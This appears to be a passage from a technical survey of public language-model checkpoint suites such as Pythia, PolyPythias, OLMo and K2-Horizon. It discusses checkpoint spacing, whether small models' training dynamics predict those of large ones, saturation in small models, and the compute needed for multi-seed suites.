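A dip that lasts at least as long as the gap between checkpoints must fall on one of them. But one low score doesn't establish a dip, because the checkpoint file may be faulty. An event that lasts two gaps must fall on at least two checkpoints, which also give a rough idea of its slope. The table gives both lengths, calculated from step numbers and batch sizes. The gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints double, so the lengths there depend on n, the token count at which the event begins.

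| Suite | Part of the run | Shortest event certain to fall on one checkpoint | Shortest event certain to fall on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | Steps 1 to 512 | n | 3n |
| Dahiya and Blondin's Pythia-160M | Steps 100 to 3,000 | 0.1B tokens | 0.2B |
| Pythia and PolyPythias | From step 1,000 | 2.1B | 4.2B |
| OLMo 2 1B early-training | First 76B tokens | 2.1B | 4.2B |
| MultiBERTs | Up to step 200,000 | 2.6B at most | 5.2B at most |
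| Amber | Whole run | 3.5B | 7B |
| OLMo 2 7B | Steps 1,000 to 9,000 | 4.2B | 8.4B |
| CrystalCoder | Whole run, on average | 9.7B | 19B |
| K2-65B | Whole run, on average | 10B | 20B |
| Olmo 3 32B | Near 2.2T tokens, in Wen and colleagues' tests | About 20B | About 40B |
| OLMo 2 1B, official run | Early pretraining | 21B | 42B |
| BLOOM 1.1B | From step 100,000 | About 57B | About 114B |
| SmolLM3 | First phase | 94B | 189B |
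| K2-Horizon 7B | Whole run, on average | At least 313B | At least 626B |

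## Can small models show how large ones develop?

The most closely spaced public checkpoints mostly come from small models. The largest Pythia model has 12B parameters and the largest PolyPythias model has 410M, while K2-Horizon goes up to 375B. Results from the small suites apply to large models only if small and large models develop in similar ways.

### Correlated curves

The most direct evidence that small models can show how large ones develop comes from the probes in PolyPythias. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues joined the probe results for all seven language tasks at all checkpoints into one series, then correlated the series for every pair of sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle. The researchers conclude that small models are a strong guide to how stable the representations of larger ones are.

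A high correlation is easy to get from curves that rise and then flatten. These invented accuracy scores show why:

| Tokens | 0.1B | 1B | 2B | 5B | 20B | 50B | 100B | 300B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| Small model | 10 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.99, even though the small model gets worse after 20 billion tokens while the large one keeps improving. Over the last four checkpoints, the correlation is −1. The overall correlation is high mostly because neither model has learned anything at the early checkpoints and both have at the later ones.

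Joining the tasks raises the correlation further. If models of every size score high on parts of speech and low on sentiment, the joined series will correlate even if the scores change at different times. Van der Wal and colleagues also averaged the correlations using the Fisher transformation, which favours high values. Under it, correlations of 0.90 and 0.99 average to 0.97 instead of 0.945.

The subspace angle is a somewhat harder test because it rises and then falls, but it roughly follows the learning rate, whose schedule has the same shape for all model sizes. A better comparison would take one task at a time and correlate the changes between checkpoints, or compare the token counts at which each model is halfway through its rise.

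Other results support the case for small models without relying on such correlations. The n-gram peaks come in the same order in models from 14M to 12B parameters, and the circuit for the repeated-name task has the same main steps from 160M to 2.8B. Training maps fitted to small models can be used to identify the broken 410M runs, and the 410M model's memorisation profile resembles the 12B model's.

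The PolyPythias correlations cover a 29-fold range of sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. Compared with the 410M model, Pythia-12B is another 29 times the size, and K2-Horizon's largest model is about 900 times the size.

### Loss curves that coincide

The K2 team compared the loss curves of much larger models, dividing each model's loss by its median over the last 1% of the run. The curves for the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B K2-Horizon models then followed nearly the same path through 22 trillion tokens. The division makes all the curves end at 1, but it doesn't make them match earlier in training.

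Such agreement depends on the training recipe. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that loss curves coincide across sizes when developers choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay optimally for the amount of training text. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, whose tokens per parameter and weight decay timescale vary, do not coincide. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a poor rule for scaling the settings with model size can keep the curves from coinciding even among small models whose final losses are almost identical.

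Pythia wasn't designed for this kind of comparison, because its small models train on far more text per parameter than its large ones.

The K2-Horizon curves don't show whether development follows the total token count or the fraction of the run completed, because all four models trained for the same number of tokens. Matching loss curves also don't imply that particular abilities appear at the same time. In their *Position* paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that predicting loss is routine and that the remaining challenge is to predict capabilities, biases and robustness.

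The K2 team's choice of training text shows the difference between copying a small model's result and extrapolating from several small models. It compared three mixes of text, with an emphasis on web text, mathematics or instruction-style data. In 1.5B models, the instruction-heavy mix had the best average score on 13 benchmarks (40.5) and the web-heavy mix had the worst (36.6). Instead of choosing the winner, the team made a prediction in two steps:

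1. For each mix, it trained 33 models of 36M to 1.5B parameters and fitted a formula for how the loss on several kinds of text falls with model size and token count.
2. It used other runs, with up to 7B parameters, to fit a formula that predicts benchmark scores from those losses.

For a 31.2B model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the prediction was 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The order had reversed, and the team used a web-heavy mix.

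The reversal is an untested prediction, because the team didn't train a large model on each mix. The prediction is for a model about 20 times the size of the largest one used to fit the loss formula, and for 340 times the largest token count. The formula also predicts the reversal for a 3.6B model trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the extra training text may matter more than the extra parameters.

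### Small models that get worse

Some real models decline like the small model in the invented table. In PolyPythias, benchmark accuracy drops between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens) for every size except 410M. This drop, which researchers call saturation, is largest in the smallest models.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the loss of the original Pythia models on 50,000 tokens from the Pile. In models with up to 410M parameters, the loss started to rise again late in training, although the models were still training on the same kind of text. Between the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the end of training, Pythia-160M's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 73.4% on the SciQ science questions and from 46.5% to 43.2% on the easier ARC questions.

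Godey and colleagues trace saturation to the unembedding, the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Each token's row has d numbers, where d is the model's width. If d is small, the model can't produce every pattern of probabilities, whatever its activations are.

The problem is easiest to see with d = 1. Suppose the rows for "tea", "coffee" and "water" are 1, 0 and −1. A positive activation makes "tea" the most likely token, and a negative one makes "water" the most likely. No activation can make "coffee" the most likely. A few hundred dimensions are far less restrictive, but there are 50,000 tokens to separate.

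To find out how many dimensions matter, Godey and colleagues froze several trained models, replaced their unembeddings with versions limited to r dimensions, and trained the replacements on about 150 million tokens. Predictions became noticeably worse when r fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size.

This limit explains why a narrow model might stop improving, but not why it gets worse, because the limit is there from the first step. The decline coincides with a change in the unembedding, which in the small Pythias gradually spreads its strength more evenly over its directions, then abruptly concentrates it in a few. At about the same time, the last-layer activations come to point in similar directions. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this collapse to the two failed 410M runs, whose singular values also changed sharply when their accuracy dropped.

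The collapse is only correlated with the decline, and not in every model. The loss of the original 410M model also rises late in training, but its last-layer activations don't crowd together like those of the smaller models. The smallest Pythias are also the narrowest and have the most training text per parameter, so the suite can't separate these two possible causes. The 0.9B K2-Horizon could help separate them, because it is 1,536 dimensions wide and trained on about 5,600 tokens per parameter, more than Pythia-70M. If its loss on held-out text also rises late in training, narrowness can't be the only cause.

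Until the cause is clear, researchers shouldn't assume that a small Pythia's later training resembles a large one's. The last two transitions in the training maps of the 14M to 160M models fall between steps 58,000 and 108,000, and the maps are based partly on singular values, so some of these transitions may reflect saturation, which the larger Pythias don't show.

### Behaviour that small models don't show

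Large models can also get worse in ways that small ones don't. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70M to 12B parameters, at eight points in training between 4 and 300 billion tokens. It used 12 tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones in earlier work. Van der Wal and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of saturation in small models, but it reports nearly the opposite.

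On five of the tasks, accuracy fell during training, and it fell more in larger models. In one of these tasks, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word, for example to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". More training and larger size both strengthen the model's memory of the original ending, "fonder".

In another task, the model must repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes. Only the 12B model got worse at this with more training, so anyone who tested models only up to 6.9B would have concluded that more training helps. A regression across all eight sizes didn't reveal the decline either, because it showed accuracy improving with both model size and token count.

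The size at which this decline starts may differ in other suites. Michaelov and Bergen compare their results with those of McKenzie and colleagues, who followed Anthropic models through 400 billion tokens of training. The 52B Anthropic model got worse at repeating sentences, but the 13B model didn't. Both studies had one run per size, so the difference between their results could come from the training recipe or from chance.

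Small models can also fail to develop the ability or pattern being studied. Four of the eight benchmarks in PolyPythias are too hard for every size up to 410M, so accuracy stays at chance throughout training. In the OLMo 2 experiments with labels in the prompt, the 7B model learned to retrieve a label by its class, but the 1B model never did. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs of larger models become more alike again late in training, while runs of the smallest don't.

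### Size, seeds and spacing

A suite with large models, many seeds and closely spaced checkpoints would settle many of these questions, but it would take far more compute and storage. The table shows estimated compute for several releases relative to one Pythia-12B run, calculated by multiplying parameters, tokens and seeds. For K2-Horizon 375B, the estimate includes only the roughly 24B parameters active for each token.

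| Models | Seeds per size | Public checkpoints per run | Compute for all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias, 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 | 0.6 |
| Pythia-12B | 1 | 154 | 1 |
| Llama-2-style 7B (Madaan and colleagues) | 10 | None | 4 |
| K2-65B | 1 | 140 | 25 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1 | All intermediate checkpoints | 49 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 1 | 68, later phases included | 99 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 1 | 69, later phases included | 195 |

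All 50 PolyPythias runs together took less compute than one Pythia-12B run. Training ten seeds of Olmo 3 32B would take about 490 times as much compute as that Pythia-12B run.

Saving more checkpoints takes hardly any training compute, but they must be stored and tested. The final weights of the 375B K2-Horizon take up 758 gigabytes, so a Pythia-style set of 154 checkpoints would need about 117 terabytes for one seed.

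The ten 7B runs in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) would have been the most useful addition to PolyPythias, but Madaan and colleagues didn't release the 21 checkpoints they analysed from each run. Each run trained for 50,000 steps of 4.1 million tokens, or about 205 billion tokens. One evaluation job covering 13 benchmarks took 3.5 hours on eight GPUs, so testing all 210 checkpoints would take about 5,900 GPU-hours if each needed one such job.

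*K2-Horizon* doesn't fill this gap, because it has only one pretraining run per size. Another 2026 study, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained three seeds at 3B, but only for one part of its experiments, because repeating all of them would have taken too much compute. Its baseline models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of downstream tasks. That spread is about as large as the standard deviation between checkpoints (0.5 points), which suggests that average scores depend little on the seed at 3B. Three runs are too few to show how often a run fails, since only two of the 50 runs in PolyPythias failed.

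### What the largest suites can add

K2-65B trained on about as much text per parameter as Pythia-12B, so researchers can use it to test whether Pythia's findings about later training hold in a model five times larger. But the two models differ in training data and recipe, so any difference in how they develop might not come from size. K2-65B's checkpoints are too far apart to show when changes happen in the first few billion tokens.

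Olmo 3 32B has a 7B counterpart from the same generation. The 32B checkpoints are close enough together to show reversals in late training that a sparser suite would miss. But with one run of each size, researchers can't tell whether a reversal is typical of 32B models or particular to this run.

**K2-Horizon** allows the best-controlled comparison of large sizes. Its 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches, so differences between them can't come from the text or its order. However, their learning rates differ, and the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the random initial weights. The public checkpoints are also too far apart to show early development. The other matched pair, 3.7B and 36B, has a similar number of active parameters per token, so it is useful for comparing an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model.

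Nearly every claim about when abilities appear in models above 65B is an extrapolation. Tigges and colleagues dated induction heads and analysed circuits in Pythia models only up to 2.8B. Public evidence on how the random seed affects a run's development covers models only up to 410M, and evidence on the order in which models learn n-grams covers models only up to 12B. The detailed record of the 375B K2-Horizon includes its loss, restarts and some benchmark scores, which is enough to study its instability but not to determine when its circuits formed or whether a second run would have developed the same way.
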